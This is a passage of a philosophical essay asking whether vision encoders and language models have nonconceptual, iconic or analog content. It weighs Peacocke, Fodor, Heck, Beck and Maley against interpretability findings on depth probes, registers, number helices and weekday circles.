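El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, ran into this problem when they tested encoders for depth. Models trained to estimate real distances for single objects mostly predicted the object's average distance and missed its details, so the researchers rescaled each object's depth to run from 0 to 1. A scenario built from such estimates would include enlarged and shrunken copies of every layout that fits, and so would not represent a definite distance. This differs from the unit-free content that Peacocke attributes to human perception, because the observer sees the chip at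 a definite distance without measuring it in any unit.

The camera can serve as a geometrical origin, but Peacocke's axes belong to a body. An observer can turn or reach to her left, whereas for the encoder left is just one side of the picture. If someone tilts the camera, the top of the picture no longer corresponds to up in the room. A robot that used the camera to guide its arm could link directions in the picture to movements, which would give more reason to speak of a scenario centred on the robot.

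Positioning the scenario is harder still. The photograph may show a table in another city, years ago, rather than the space around the computer running the model. Stipulating that the scenario concerns the space in front of the camera would not cover every input, because the same encoder also accepts a chip drawn by a computer. In that case there was never a camera or a scene, so nothing could make the scenario correct or incorrect.

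### Squares and diamonds

Scenarios also miss some differences in how things look. Ernst Mach's example is a square tilted by 45 degrees, which people can see either as a tilted square or as an upright diamond. Every point on the figure has the same values either way, so the scenario is the same. Peacocke therefore adds a second layer, *proto-propositional* content, which consists of individuals, properties and relations rather than concepts. People who see the figure as a square perceive its symmetry about the lines that bisect its sides, while those who see it as a diamond perceive its symmetry about the lines that bisect its angles. They can perceive these symmetries without having the concept of symmetry.

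Peacocke's *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?* (2001) gives a musical example of the same thing. Middle C and the F sharp above it, played together, can sound like an augmented fourth or a diminished fifth, even to a listener who knows neither term.

Michael Tye explains Mach's figure more simply. He holds that the perceiver represents the figure as square both times, but also as tilted in one case and upright in the other. Tye regards this content as nonconceptual, yet it consists of objects and properties, as the content of a belief does on a Russellian theory. If Tye is right, the example gives no reason to think that perception has a special kind of content.

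Peacocke wants perception to give people reasons for applying concepts such as "red" and "square". Castellano also objects that a scenario cannot do this, because it can't present the circumstances in which such a concept applies, such as an object's being red. Proto-propositions, Peacocke's second layer of content, seem better suited because they attribute properties to individuals. But this gives them the subject-predicate structure of thoughts, and Castellano argues that Peacocke gives them the role of concepts while denying that they are conceptual. The objection is mainly about justification, which matters less for an encoder than for a person. But it also shows that the more structure Peacocke adds with this second layer, the less perceptual content differs from the content of a thought.

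An encoder normally produces the same vectors for the same picture, so it can't switch between seeing a square and seeing a diamond as people do. Stretching the picture could still help show which figure the encoder treats it as. Stretching the tilted square along a diagonal gives a rhombus, which keeps the symmetry about the bisectors of the angles, while stretching it along a side gives a rectangle, which keeps the symmetry about the bisectors of the sides. If equal amounts of stretching changed the vectors much less for the rhombus, this would be some evidence that the encoder treats the original as a diamond.

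### Probing encoders for depth and orientation

Some encoders carry much of the information that a scenario requires. El Banani and colleagues froze ten vision models and trained probes to predict the distance and orientation of the surface at every pixel, using indoor scenes from the NYUv2 dataset and single objects from the NAVI dataset. The probes were nonlinear and combined several layers, because a network might store geometry in a complicated form or in more than one place.

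DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, did best. Its depth maps showed details such as a cow's ear, and its estimates of orientation were competitive with the leading systems' estimates. CLIP, which learned from captions, gave blurred maps that seemed to reflect rough rules such as "floor pixels are close". Two encoders that both recognise objects well can therefore differ greatly in how much of a scenario one can build from them.

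The two kinds of estimate also failed in different places. For DINOv2 on the indoor scenes, the correlation between errors in depth and errors in orientation was 0.37 when the researchers compared whole images and only 0.13 when they compared pixels. They attribute this to the different visual cues that the two tasks rely on. These differences make it difficult to combine the estimates into one scenario. If the depths imply a wall that slopes away to the right, but the orientations imply a wall that faces the camera, then no layout fits both and *S* is empty. Every inconsistent state would then have the same empty content. Human vision raises a similar problem, since people can see impossible objects in Escher's drawings and can tell one such drawing from another.

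El Banani and colleagues also tested whether encoders represent a surface in the same way from different viewpoints. They took the vector for a patch in one view and looked for the most similar vector in another view, without training a probe. Most models matched points well after small changes of viewpoint but very poorly after large ones, which for objects went up to 120 degrees. The match was often the right kind of part but didn't account for how the object had turned. If the vector for one chair leg matches the vector for a different leg of the same chair, it encodes something closer to the category "chair leg" than to a position in space.

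Later work has reduced this weakness. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method that keeps matching errors low even at extreme angles, and a probe that predicts surface orientations in a single 3D frame shared by all the views. The paper concludes that, because the encoder stayed frozen, the probe "merely reads out" structure already present. But the probe used self-attention to combine information from several views, so it may have computed part of the alignment itself.

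Even a perfect probe would not show what kind of content the activations have. A depth map can specify a scenario, but so can 4,096 sentences of the form "the nearest surface in direction *i* is *d* metres away", and both would be accurate in the same circumstances. The probe produces a map because the researchers trained it to. They could also train a probe on the same activations to answer "Is the chip in front of the mug?", and its success would not show that the encoder contains a sentence.

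Evidence about the parts of a state would be more informative. Lande (2020), in *Mental structures*, proposes to find the parts by asking which mental states can, cannot or must occur together. In one of Lande's examples, Habak and colleagues (2004) asked people whether an outline was a perfect circle while it sat between a larger and a smaller outline. The task became much harder when the bumps on the surrounding outlines lined up with those on the target. This suggests that people cannot represent the whole shape without representing how its segments curve, perhaps because the representation of the whole shape contains representations of the segments. In an encoder, one could erase information about the curves in a few patches and check whether information about the whole shape disappears too.

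### Do patch vectors form a picture?

Fodor's version of the content view starts from pictures. According to his *picture principle*, every part of a picture of something is a picture of part of that thing. If you cut the photograph of the chip in half, each half shows part of the scene. But there is a privileged way to divide a sentence, which Fodor calls its canonical decomposition. "The chip is red" divides into "the chip" and "is red", while the fragment "chip is" stands for nothing. Pictures have no canonical decomposition, because however you cut them, each piece shows part of the scene. Fodor calls representations without a canonical decomposition *iconic*.

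A photograph has no names or predicates, so on Fodor's view it shows the chip without representing it *as* a chip or as a square of card. A camera can take the photograph without having any concepts. He therefore regards iconic content as nonconceptual.

*Jerry Fodor on non-conceptual content* (Balog 2009) explains Fodor's evidence for iconic states in people. Searching a list for someone with red hair generally takes longer if the list is longer. But one can search a group photograph by laying a filter over it that passes only reddish light, and this takes about as long for 25 people as for five. So if a mental process doesn't slow down with more items, that is some evidence that it uses iconic representations. Fodor's best example comes from Béla Julesz's experiments with patterns of random dots. Each eye sees almost the same pattern, but some dots are slightly shifted, and the shifted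 area seems to stand out in depth.

This test doesn't work for the encoder. Gemma 3 puts every photograph through the same grid, so the encoder does the same amount of computation whether the photograph shows one chip or fifty. That would be true even if its vectors worked like a list, so we have to look at the parts directly.

It is not obvious what the parts are. Balog points out that an arbitrary piece of a brain event is unlikely to depict part of what the whole represents, and the same goes for a single number in an activation vector. Whole patch vectors are better candidates. They fit the picture principle well at first, because the encoder computes each initial vector only from the pixels of its own patch. Self-attention then changes them. In simplified form,

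*v*ᵢ′ = *v*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*Wv*ⱼ

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight that patch *i* gives to patch *j*, and *W* is a learned matrix.

This mixing doesn't necessarily break the principle, because what a part depicts can depend on its surroundings even if it depicts only its own region. Balog notes that the patch of paint that shows Judas's eyes in Leonardo's *Last Supper* might show a snake's markings in another painting. A clearer violation would be a patch vector that carries information about a different part of the scene.

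In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found many such vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had a norm, or length, between 0 and 100, but 2.37 per cent had a norm above 150. These long vectors mostly came from uniform areas of background. They trained linear probes on single vectors of each kind, with the following results.

| What the probe predicts from one vector | Ordinary patches, % correct | High-norm patches, % correct |
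|---|---|---|
| The patch's position in the image | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| The image's category in ImageNet | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| The type of aircraft in the image | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| The type of car in the image | 10.8 | 85.2 |

A patch of empty sky can therefore carry information about which aircraft is elsewhere in the picture. The ImageNet row shows that high-norm patches are not a completely special case. A probe could often identify the image's category from one ordinary patch chosen at random, although a 14-pixel-wide square of the photograph would rarely be enough to identify it.

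A vector can carry information without representing it, but Darcet and colleagues suspect that the network uses these vectors. They hypothesise that large models learn to recognise patches with little useful detail, discard that detail, and store information about the whole image there instead. When they retrained the network with *registers*, extra vectors that belong to no patch, the high-norm patches disappeared. In one DINOv2 model, the error of a linear depth probe also fell slightly, from 0.378 to 0.366.

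*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the long vectors to a small set of neurons. Adding registers to a trained model, without retraining it, worked about as well as training with them. This suggests that the stored information never depended on where the background patch was, as it would if the patch were part of a picture.

Researchers are still working out what these vectors do. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2 per cent of vectors in each model as outliers. Every model has outliers by that definition, so it also matters what they carry. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that in DINOv2, registers correspond more closely to high-level visual concepts, and high-norm patches to structure and texture. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*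 (2026) investigates whether feedback from the class token into the patches causes the problem. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a 3D vision model that gives each image its own registers and uses them to exchange information between images. It keeps the registers for later tasks, whereas earlier models usually discarded them at the end.

Registers make an encoder's grid of patches more like a picture, but the registers themselves don't depict particular parts of the scene. They are a few extra vectors that concern the whole image, or even several images. Fodor's principle can therefore apply only to the grid, which is only roughly iconic.

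### Heck's argument from maps

None of this answers followers of Stalnaker, who would use sets of possible worlds as the contents of both perception and belief. Heck's 2007 argument does address their position. Heck starts from the premise that we attribute contents to explain what people think and do. For this, contents must be distinct and also stand in the right relations to one another. Assigning each belief its own ordinal number (first, second, third and so on) would make the contents distinct, but we couldn't tell from the numbers 12 and 57 why someone who holds those two beliefs also tends to believe their conjunction.

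Real numbers are suited to measuring temperature because their order matches the order from colder to hotter. Structured propositions suit beliefs because their parts recombine as the generality constraint requires, and this structure helps explain why the constraint holds. Heck concludes that the kind of content a state has depends on which generalisations such states obey and on what explains those generalisations.

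Different generalisations hold for cognitive maps, the mental maps that people use to find their way around. Describing the relative position of every pair of landmarks on a map with 20 landmarks would take 190 statements, which could come in any order because the map has no such order. No map is the negation of another, and no map shows that the café is *either* by the river *or* by the station. No map shows two buildings in exactly the same place, although a sentence can describe them that way.

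The difference is clearest when a map turns out to be wrong. If the café has moved, you move one marker, and up to 19 of the 190 relations change with it. Describing this as a change in beliefs takes a long and untidy list of revisions. Describing it with sets of possible worlds is no clearer, because the old and new sets have no worlds in common. The two sets do share most of a spatial layout, and Heck therefore takes the layout itself, or "spatial distribution", to be the content.

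Heck thinks that visual content is similar, and suggests that vision may represent some relations only between neighbouring things. Someone might see that *a* is closer than *b* and that *b* is closer than *c*, yet have to work out that *a* is closer than *c*. Similarly, a person looking at a ten-by-ten grid of patches in various blues may be unable to say whether two patches in opposite corners look the same, even when they have the same shade. By contrast, somebody who believes that her laptop is grey and that her car is grey can easily tell that she is using one concept twice. Heck presents these ideas about vision as empirical suggestions.

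An obvious worry is that all these differences concern vehicles. Perhaps maps and sentences are different sorts of vehicle for the same sort of content. Heck replies that the vehicles alone don't explain behaviour. Suppose you would look for your keys in the kitchen both before and after updating your map. To explain this, one has to mention that both versions represent the keys as being there, and not just that the two versions have similar parts. (Toribio, in *Compositionality, Iconicity, and Perceptual Nonconceptualism*, also defends this step from structure to content.)

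Applying the argument to an encoder requires finding out which generalisations hold for its states. Vector arithmetic is a poor guide to this. Every vector *v* has a negative, −*v*, but the negative of the vector for a red27 patch need not represent the patch as *not* being red27. Similarly, the average of the vectors for a near surface and a far one need not mean "near or far". El Banani's depth probes show that such cases can be hard to interpret. They divide depth into bins, so a probe might put half its weight on one metre and half on three. This split looks like a disjunction, which a map cannot represent, but it may only reflect uncertainty in the probe.

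### Do maps and perceptions really lack the structure of thought?

Duhau (2009), in *Conceptuality and Generality*, objects to the premise that thoughts satisfy the generality constraint and perceptions do not. The argument is interesting only if this premise is true, and not merely by definition. Duhau considers several readings of the constraint and finds none that meets this condition.

| What has to combine | Thoughts | Perceptions | Problem for the premise |
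|---|---|---|---|
| Each component with at least one other | Satisfy it | Plausibly satisfy it | It doesn't separate them |
| Every component with every other | Fail | Fail | "Sky Mary kites run" isn't a possible thought |
| Subjects with predicates, perhaps only where the result makes sense | May satisfy it | Fail | The constraint assumes the grammar of thought or language, so perceptions fail by definition |
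| Components of one mental system with those of some other systems | Satisfy it | Satisfy it | Perceptions supply material to other systems |

Duhau also doubts the examples from vision. The generality constraint concerns what someone is able to represent. A person who fails to see that two distant patches match may still be able to see such matches in better conditions.

An encoder passes a modest version of the test. It can process a photograph with red27 on the left and blue on the right, and also one with the colours swapped, so its states can combine either colour with either place. Any useful vision system can probably do this.

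Maps may have more of the structure of thought than Heck allows. A small cross on a map means a church purely by convention, and its position picks out a place. Together they represent that place as having a church. Anyone who can draw a map with a church in one place and a pub in another can also draw the map with the two swapped, which is the pattern the generality constraint describes. We can also combine maps and sentences in reasoning. If a map shows that the only church is by the river, and you read on a sign that the church is closed, you can infer that a building by the river is closed.

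This objection also weakens the rest of Heck's case. A simple language could have only sentences that give the coordinates of things, such as "café at (3, 5)", and no words for "not" or "or". Its sentences would have subjects and predicates, but like a map, it couldn't express negation or disjunction. If the café moved, only one sentence in a list of 20 would have to change. So the lack of negation and the ease of updating are compatible with predicate structure. Heck can still say that a list of sentences has an order and a map doesn't, but little of this contrast remains if we treat the sentences as an unordered collection.

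A grid of patch vectors could work like either a map or this simple language, since each vector carries information about a place and what is there. An experiment could at least rule out a third possibility, that the model stores spatial relations separately, as a long list of beliefs would. Researchers could edit the patch vectors for the chip so that a probe reads it as farther away than the mug, then ask the language model which is nearer. If the model still answered that the chip was nearer, even though its estimate of the chip's distance had changed, it would probably be getting the relation from somewhere other than the layout.

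## The claim about content: analog representation

Some nonconceptualists state the content view in terms of analog representation, of which maps and photographs are standard examples. They hold that perceptions represent the world in analog form, while beliefs represent it in digital form. Philosophers use "analog" in several senses, and a vector can be analog in one sense but not another. A network's activations may therefore not be analog in every sense, even though they are vectors of finely graded numbers.

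### Dretske's cup of coffee

Dretske (1983), in *Knowledge and the flow of information*, describes perception as a process that codes information in analog form, so that conceptual processes can later select from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the two forms for a single fact, that some object *s* is F. A signal carries this fact in digital form if it carries no information about *s* beyond the fact and what follows from it, and in analog form if it carries further information about *s*. In Dretske's example, the statement "The cup has coffee in it" carries that fact in digital form, while a photograph of the cup carries it in analog form because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is.

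By this definition, the patch vectors for the red27 chip carry the fact that the chip is red in analog form if they also carry information about its exact shade or its shape. The model's answer, "red", carries the same fact in digital form. This difference resembles Dretske's distinction between seeing a duck and recognising it as a duck.

However, whether a signal is analog in this sense depends on which fact we ask about. The patch vectors carry their most specific information about the chip in digital form, because they carry nothing more specific about it. The sentence "The chip is crimson" carries the information that the chip is red in analog form, because it also carries something more specific, and so does the belief that the chip is crimson. If being analog in this sense made a content nonconceptual, many beliefs would have nonconceptual content. A nonconceptualist could reply that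 perceptions always carry extra information, whereas a belief can represent only that the chip is red. That may be true, but it seems to be a difference in how much the two states represent, and the content view requires a difference in the kind of content they have.

### Maley's thermometer

Corey Maley's definition is about how a vehicle relates to what it represents. In a mercury thermometer, the column gets taller as the temperature rises. A digital thermometer changes from "14" to "15", which is a different pattern but not a greater one. Maley, in *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation*, makes the contrast precise. A representation of a quantity *Q* is analog if some magnitude *P* of the representation specifies *Q* and preserves its order. That is, whenever *q*₁ < *q*₂,

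*P*(*q*₁) ≤ *P*(*q*₂)

An increase in *P* always reflects an increase in *Q*, but a small change in *Q* may leave *P* unchanged. The resolution is the smallest change in *Q* that changes *P*.

The order has to be the natural one, from less to more, because otherwise almost any encoding would count as analog. Suppose a thermometer shows 0 °C as a height of 12 centimetres, 1 °C as 44 and 2 °C as 5. It would preserve order if we could invent an ordering in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5. Maley excludes such cases because the invented ordering has nothing to do with the heights as magnitudes.

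This definition doesn't require continuity. A clock whose second hand ticks is analog with a resolution of one second. Maley, in *Structural and Analog Representation*, also counts a photograph with only 16 levels of grey as analog. Nelson Goodman instead required an analog representation to have a third value between any two. Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, calls these the mirroring and the continuous conceptions.

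No activation in a digital computer is analog on Goodman's conception. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16, which allows at most 65,536 different values. In the most common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.001. Activation spaces are therefore only approximately continuous, although the approximation is very good for most purposes.

### Three ways to encode four numbers

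Here are three ways in which a network might encode the numbers 1 to 4.

| Number | Along a line | On separate axes (one-hot) | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.3, −1.2) |
| 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (−0.8, 0.5) |
| 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1.1, 0.9) |
| 4 | (2.4, 3.2) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.2, −0.7) |

All three use vectors of real numbers, but only the line is analog in Maley's sense. On the line, each vector's length equals the number it encodes, and the distance between two vectors equals the difference between their numbers. The one-hot vectors all have length 1, and any two of them are √2 apart, so 1 is no closer to 2 than to 4. Among the random vectors, the vector for 1 is about 0.5 away from the vector for 4 and about 2 away from the vector for 2.

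In all three encodings, the vector for 3 carries the fact that the number is greater than 2, along with the more specific fact that it is exactly 3. All three therefore carry the first fact in analog form under Dretske's definition, so the definition doesn't distinguish between them.

There is a complication for anyone who uses probes. A linear probe with the weights (1, 2, 3, 4) reads the right number off every one-hot vector:

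(1, 2, 3, 4) · (0, 0, 1, 0) = 3

The number line that the probe appears to find in the vectors is in the probe's own weights. A probe can be fitted in the same way to nearly any set of random vectors that have at least as many dimensions as there are numbers to encode. Language models use vectors with thousands of dimensions, so a successful probe is weak evidence that the vectors mirror the numbers. The distances between the vectors are better evidence, and so are the effects on the rest of the network when researchers change a vector.

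### Beck's argument from recombination

Jacob Beck gives the most direct argument from analog representation to the content view. He starts from evidence about how people and animals represent amounts. For many magnitudes, including length, duration and number above three, how easily they can tell two values apart depends on the ratio between the values, which is known as Weber's law. For example, it is as easy to distinguish a 40-inch line from a 50-inch line as a 4-inch line from a 5-inch one.

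Analog vehicles would explain this. Suppose that a neural magnitude such as a firing rate represents the number *n*, and that it varies randomly from one occasion to the next:

*x* = log *n* + noise

The average values for 4 and 5 differ by log 5 − log 4 ≈ 0.22, and so do those for 40 and 50. If the noise is the same throughout, both pairs are equally easy to confuse. If the brain instead used binary digits, and noise flipped them at random, it would mistake 40 (101000) for 32 (100000), which is one flip away, more often than for 39 (100111), which is four flips away. Beck accepts that a digital system could obey Weber's law, but thinks it would need ad hoc assumptions about the noise.

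The discussion so far concerns only vehicles. The argument about content uses the generality constraint. In *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, Beck (2011) argues that certain mental states have nonconceptual content because they fail to recombine as conceptual contents must. In a 2012 paper, he applies this argument to analog magnitude states.

A hypothetical pigeon shows how Weber's law could produce such a failure. The pigeon can tell two numbers of pecks apart only if the larger is at least 1.2 times the smaller. It can represent 40 as fewer than 50, and 38 as fewer than 48, so it can represent 38, 40 and the relation of being fewer. But it can't represent 38 as fewer than 40, because the ratio is only about 1.05. A thinker with concepts of 38, 40 and *fewer* could think that 38 is fewer than 40.

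If the argument works, it supports the content view and not just the state view, at least for those who agree with Heck that we should choose contents to fit the pattern of a subject's abilities. But the pigeon's sharp threshold is unrealistic. Beck quotes the psychologists Justin Halberda and Darko Odic, who say that, in theory, even a baby given enough trials would do slightly better than chance at comparing 10,001 dots with 10,000. If so, perhaps the pigeon can represent 38 as fewer than 40, but only unreliably. A defender could answer that thoughts don't behave like this either, since nobody finds it harder to think that 38 is fewer than 40 than to think that 38 is fewer than 48. That seems right, but the argument would then rest on an unreliable ability instead of a missing one, and the generality constraint is about which abilities a thinker has.

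*Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* offers another reply, which is that pigeons probably lack numerical concepts but could have "numerical-ish" ones, and that the states involving these could satisfy the generality constraint. For example, if a pigeon never represents exactly 38 or exactly 40 but has one rough concept that covers both, it has no separate concepts of 38 and 40 that fail to combine.

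### Chuard's reply

Philippe Chuard (2007) objects to the general inference from "analog" to "nonconceptual". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that analog and digital might be two types of vehicle, or two types of conceptual content.

A clock with hands and a digital clock illustrate the suggestion about vehicles. Both can show that it is twenty to four, and both are then right or wrong in the same circumstances, even though only the first clock's vehicle mirrors the passing of time. This suggests that some differences in structure don't affect content, although Toribio thinks it is a mistake to treat the kind of content a representation has as independent of its structure.

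Beck's 2023 paper gives a partial answer, because it defines analog content separately from analog vehicles. It starts from Peacocke's idea that you can recognise three strokes on a page as three just by looking, but you can't do this with 29. Peacocke calls the perception of the three strokes digital and that of the 29 analog. Beck points out that recognition gets worse little by little, so there is no natural place to draw this line. He instead calls content analog if recognition changes gradually as the magnitude grows, and digital if recognition stays the same or changes suddenly. Colour categories are an example of sudden change, because people are better at telling apart two points in a rainbow on either side of the border between red and orange than two points equally far apart within the red.

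Beck then models the contents with sets of Peacocke's scenarios (ways of filling the space around the perceiver). The set for a perception of seven strokes might include scenarios with five to nine strokes, and the set for a perception of 27 strokes might include scenarios with 20 to 34. The content is analog because the sets widen gradually as the number of strokes increases. He thinks perceptions have such contents because they have analog vehicles, much as thoughts might have conceptual contents because they have sentence-like vehicles.

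This shows that one can draw the distinction at the level of content, but it doesn't rule out Chuard's other suggestion, that a person can believe there are about seven strokes, or about 27, with more leeway for 27 than for seven. Her beliefs would then be true in much the same range of cases as Beck's sets allow, and she would need only the concept *about*. The failure of recombination could rule this out for the pigeon, so the case for nonconceptual content rests on that failure and not on the content's being analog.

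### Compressed number lines

These ideas can be tested in language models, where the vehicles can be measured directly. Researchers had reached different conclusions about how the models encode numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) found that the spacing between encoded numbers shrinks as the numbers get larger, roughly as it does on a logarithmic scale. Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes and concluded that the encoding is linear. Levy and Geva (2025) found a separate circular representation for each digit.

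In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five short sentences, averaged the vectors for each number, and measured the distance between every pair of averages. The fit was best in the later layers of Llama-3-8B, where differences between logarithms accounted for 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distance, while ordinary differences accounted for 14 to 32 per cent. Llama and a second model, Mistral-7B, also had compressed spacing for durations and lengths, and linear spacing was not the best fit in any later layer of either model. Cacioli thinks Zhu's probes succeeded because a linear probe can still recover the values from a smooth, compressed curve. The number of digits also affected the distances, but less.

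A compressed number line is analog in Maley's sense, since it keeps the numbers in order. It doesn't produce Weber's law by itself, because Beck's explanation also requires noise, and a network normally computes the same activations every time it receives the same sentence. However, the same number gets different vectors in different sentences, and this variation might have an effect similar to that of noise.

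Cacioli therefore tested behaviour too, with questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Llama's accuracy rose from 75 per cent when the larger number was 1.05 times the smaller to 89 per cent when it was three times the smaller. He estimated that Llama needs a difference of about 20 per cent to tell two numbers apart reliably, which is within the human range, but the margin of error ran from 4 to 36 per cent. A system that needed a 20 per cent difference would do little better than chance on numbers 5 per cent apart, where Llama scored 75 per cent, so Llama was probably not relying only on a rough sense of magnitude. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the numbers than on their ratio, although its number line was compressed in the same way.

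Both models did no better than guessing when they compared durations or distances. Their vectors for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" are in different places, so the models may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing magnitudes. Cacioli planned a single-unit version that would have settled this, but didn't run it.

To find out whether Llama uses the number line, he pushed its activations along the direction that best tracked magnitude and checked how its answers changed. In an early layer, this changed the answers about four times as much as pushing in random directions, though still by less than three percentage points. In a later layer, where the number line is clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of a random push, so that layer apparently didn't do the comparing. However, the direction may be an artifact of the probe, which fitted 26 numbers perfectly using 4,096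 dimensions. This is the problem with the one-hot vectors on a larger scale, although a separate check did find magnitude along the main axis of variation. The later layers might also use magnitude in some way that a push in one direction doesn't disturb.

### A helix for addition

The evidence that models use geometry is much stronger for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted the activations for a number *a* with a formula that combines a straight line and four circles:

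*B*(*a*) = [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

These nine quantities describe a sort of helix, which moves steadily along the line as it goes round the circles. On the circle with period 10, adding 1 to a number moves it 36 degrees, so numbers with the same last digit share a position.

Adding two numbers' angles on a circle gives the angle of their sum. On the circle with period 10, 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180 degrees. These add to 432 degrees, one full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. On the circle with period 100, the angles add to 25.2 + 18 = 43.2 degrees, the position of 12 itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, adds in roughly this way. Some attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the end of the problem, middle layers turn them into the helix for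 the answer, and later layers convert that helix into a word.

The main test replaced the activation for a problem's first number with the helix fitted to a different number, and measured how much the score for the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J it rose by 7.2 points at the most effective layer. Inserting the real activation raised it by 8.3 points, while inserting a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.1. Removing the helix from the activation hurt performance about as much as removing the whole activation. So GPT-J uses this geometry to add. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix recovered less than a general-purpose summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions. The models may therefore also encode numbers in other ways.

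Only the straight component of the helix is a number line, since it increases with the number, as Maley requires. The circle with period 10 puts 9 next to 0, so its angle mirrors the last digit and not the number's size. The circle with period 2 has just two positions, one for even numbers and one for odd, so it is closer to a digital representation than an analog one.

The helix also bears on Beck's argument. Llama3.1-8B, one of the three models, solved 98 per cent of the 10,000 possible problems, so it can combine nearly any first number with nearly any second. Its vehicles mirror numbers, at least in part, yet it doesn't fail as the pigeon does. The pigeon can't compare 38 with 40 because its magnitudes are noisy, and a sufficiently precise analog vehicle would not have this problem. This fits Chuard's suggestion that "analog" may mark a difference between vehicles.

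### Seven days in a circle

Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found that the vectors for the days of the week form a circle in calendar order, as do the vectors for the months. They tested models on 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar ones about months, and took the results as evidence that models use the circles for this arithmetic. GPT-2 also has the circles but can barely do either task.

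Even a model that can do the sums might do them some other way. The title of a paper by Feucht and colleagues (2026) states that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) cite the paper as showing that a model can arrange these concepts in a circle without using the circle to compute.

Gupta and colleagues also asked whether the points between the days mean anything. They took sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", drew a smooth curve through the average vectors for the seven days, and moved the activation around the curve in equal steps. If the circle were a continuous scale, the later layers should have responded about equally to each step. When they did this in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the later layers changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Part of this pattern came from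 the scores for the weekday names, but a weaker pattern remained without them.

They also found nothing that belongs in the gaps between days. One candidate is the time of day, since late on Monday is nearly Tuesday. Stating a time moved the vector for the day around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Intervening on the vector gave stronger evidence. Moving it halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of when a train leaves by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. With sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the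 activation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed in line with one of the two days.

Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) had earlier reported smooth changes in behaviour along the same sort of curve. But they intervened close to the output, where a change in the vector affects the scores for the next word almost directly. Gupta and colleagues also obtained a smoother response when they intervened there.

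The circle is still analog in Maley's sense. A clock with seven positions, one for each day, would show the days in order with a resolution of one day. (Strictly, the days repeat, so the order holds only within one turn, as on any clock.) On Beck's test, though, sudden changes are a sign of digital content. If we apply that test to a network's responses, the weekday vectors have an analog arrangement but digital content, so an analog vehicle doesn't guarantee analog content, even though we use the same word for both. Weekdays are themselves discrete, however, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuous properties such as colour would give the same result.

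### Counting characters

A language model that writes text in lines of fixed width has to keep track of the current line's length, although it receives chunks of text and never sees the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model adds up the lengths of the chunks and represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve that bends through a few dimensions. Attention heads then "twist" the curve, which gives an estimate of the distance to the end of the line. The model arranges its estimates so that a linear boundary separates the cases where it should start a new line from those where it should not. For example, if lines are 80 characters wide and 76 characters are already filled, a six-letter word has to go on the next line.

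Gurnee and colleagues checked this account with interventions. They also found character sequences that disrupt the counting, which they call "visual illusions". When such a sequence leads the model to break a line in the wrong place, it is natural to say that the model has misrepresented the line's length. Few other cases in language models involve an error so easy to describe.

### Does unused structure represent anything?

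In some of these cases the network computes with the geometry, and in others the geometry is present but the network apparently doesn't use it. Maley and Fintan Mallory disagree about how to describe the second kind of case.

Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a single model contains several kinds of vehicle in several formats. Some are mere labels, such as the arbitrary numbers that certain tokenisation methods assign to pieces of text. Others are analog, which for Mallory means that the system of vehicles mirrors some structure in the world. *Structural* representation also requires that relations between vehicles represent relations between things, which they do only if the network performs operations that exploit the relations between vehicles.

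Attention is Mallory's main example of such an operation. In simplified form, the attention score between two positions *i* and *j* is

*s*ᵢⱼ = (*W*_Q *v*ᵢ) · (*W*_K *v*ⱼ)

where *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are the activation vectors there, and *W*_Q and *W*_K are learned matrices. The score depends on how the two vectors are related once the matrices have transformed them, and it affects how much information passes from one position to the other. An attention head can therefore make use of relations that no single vector contains. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress everything into one vector and have no operation for comparing embeddings.

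Maley holds that analog and structural representation are the same thing, so a map differs from a thermometer only in mirroring what it represents along more dimensions. He also distinguishes representations from the computations that use them. A simple wind gauge and a Second World War bombsight both represent wind speed in analog form, though the gauge does almost nothing with it and the bombsight processes it with thousands of moving parts. Mallory accepts Maley's point that several vehicles may represent the same thing, but does not accept that analog and structural representation are identical.

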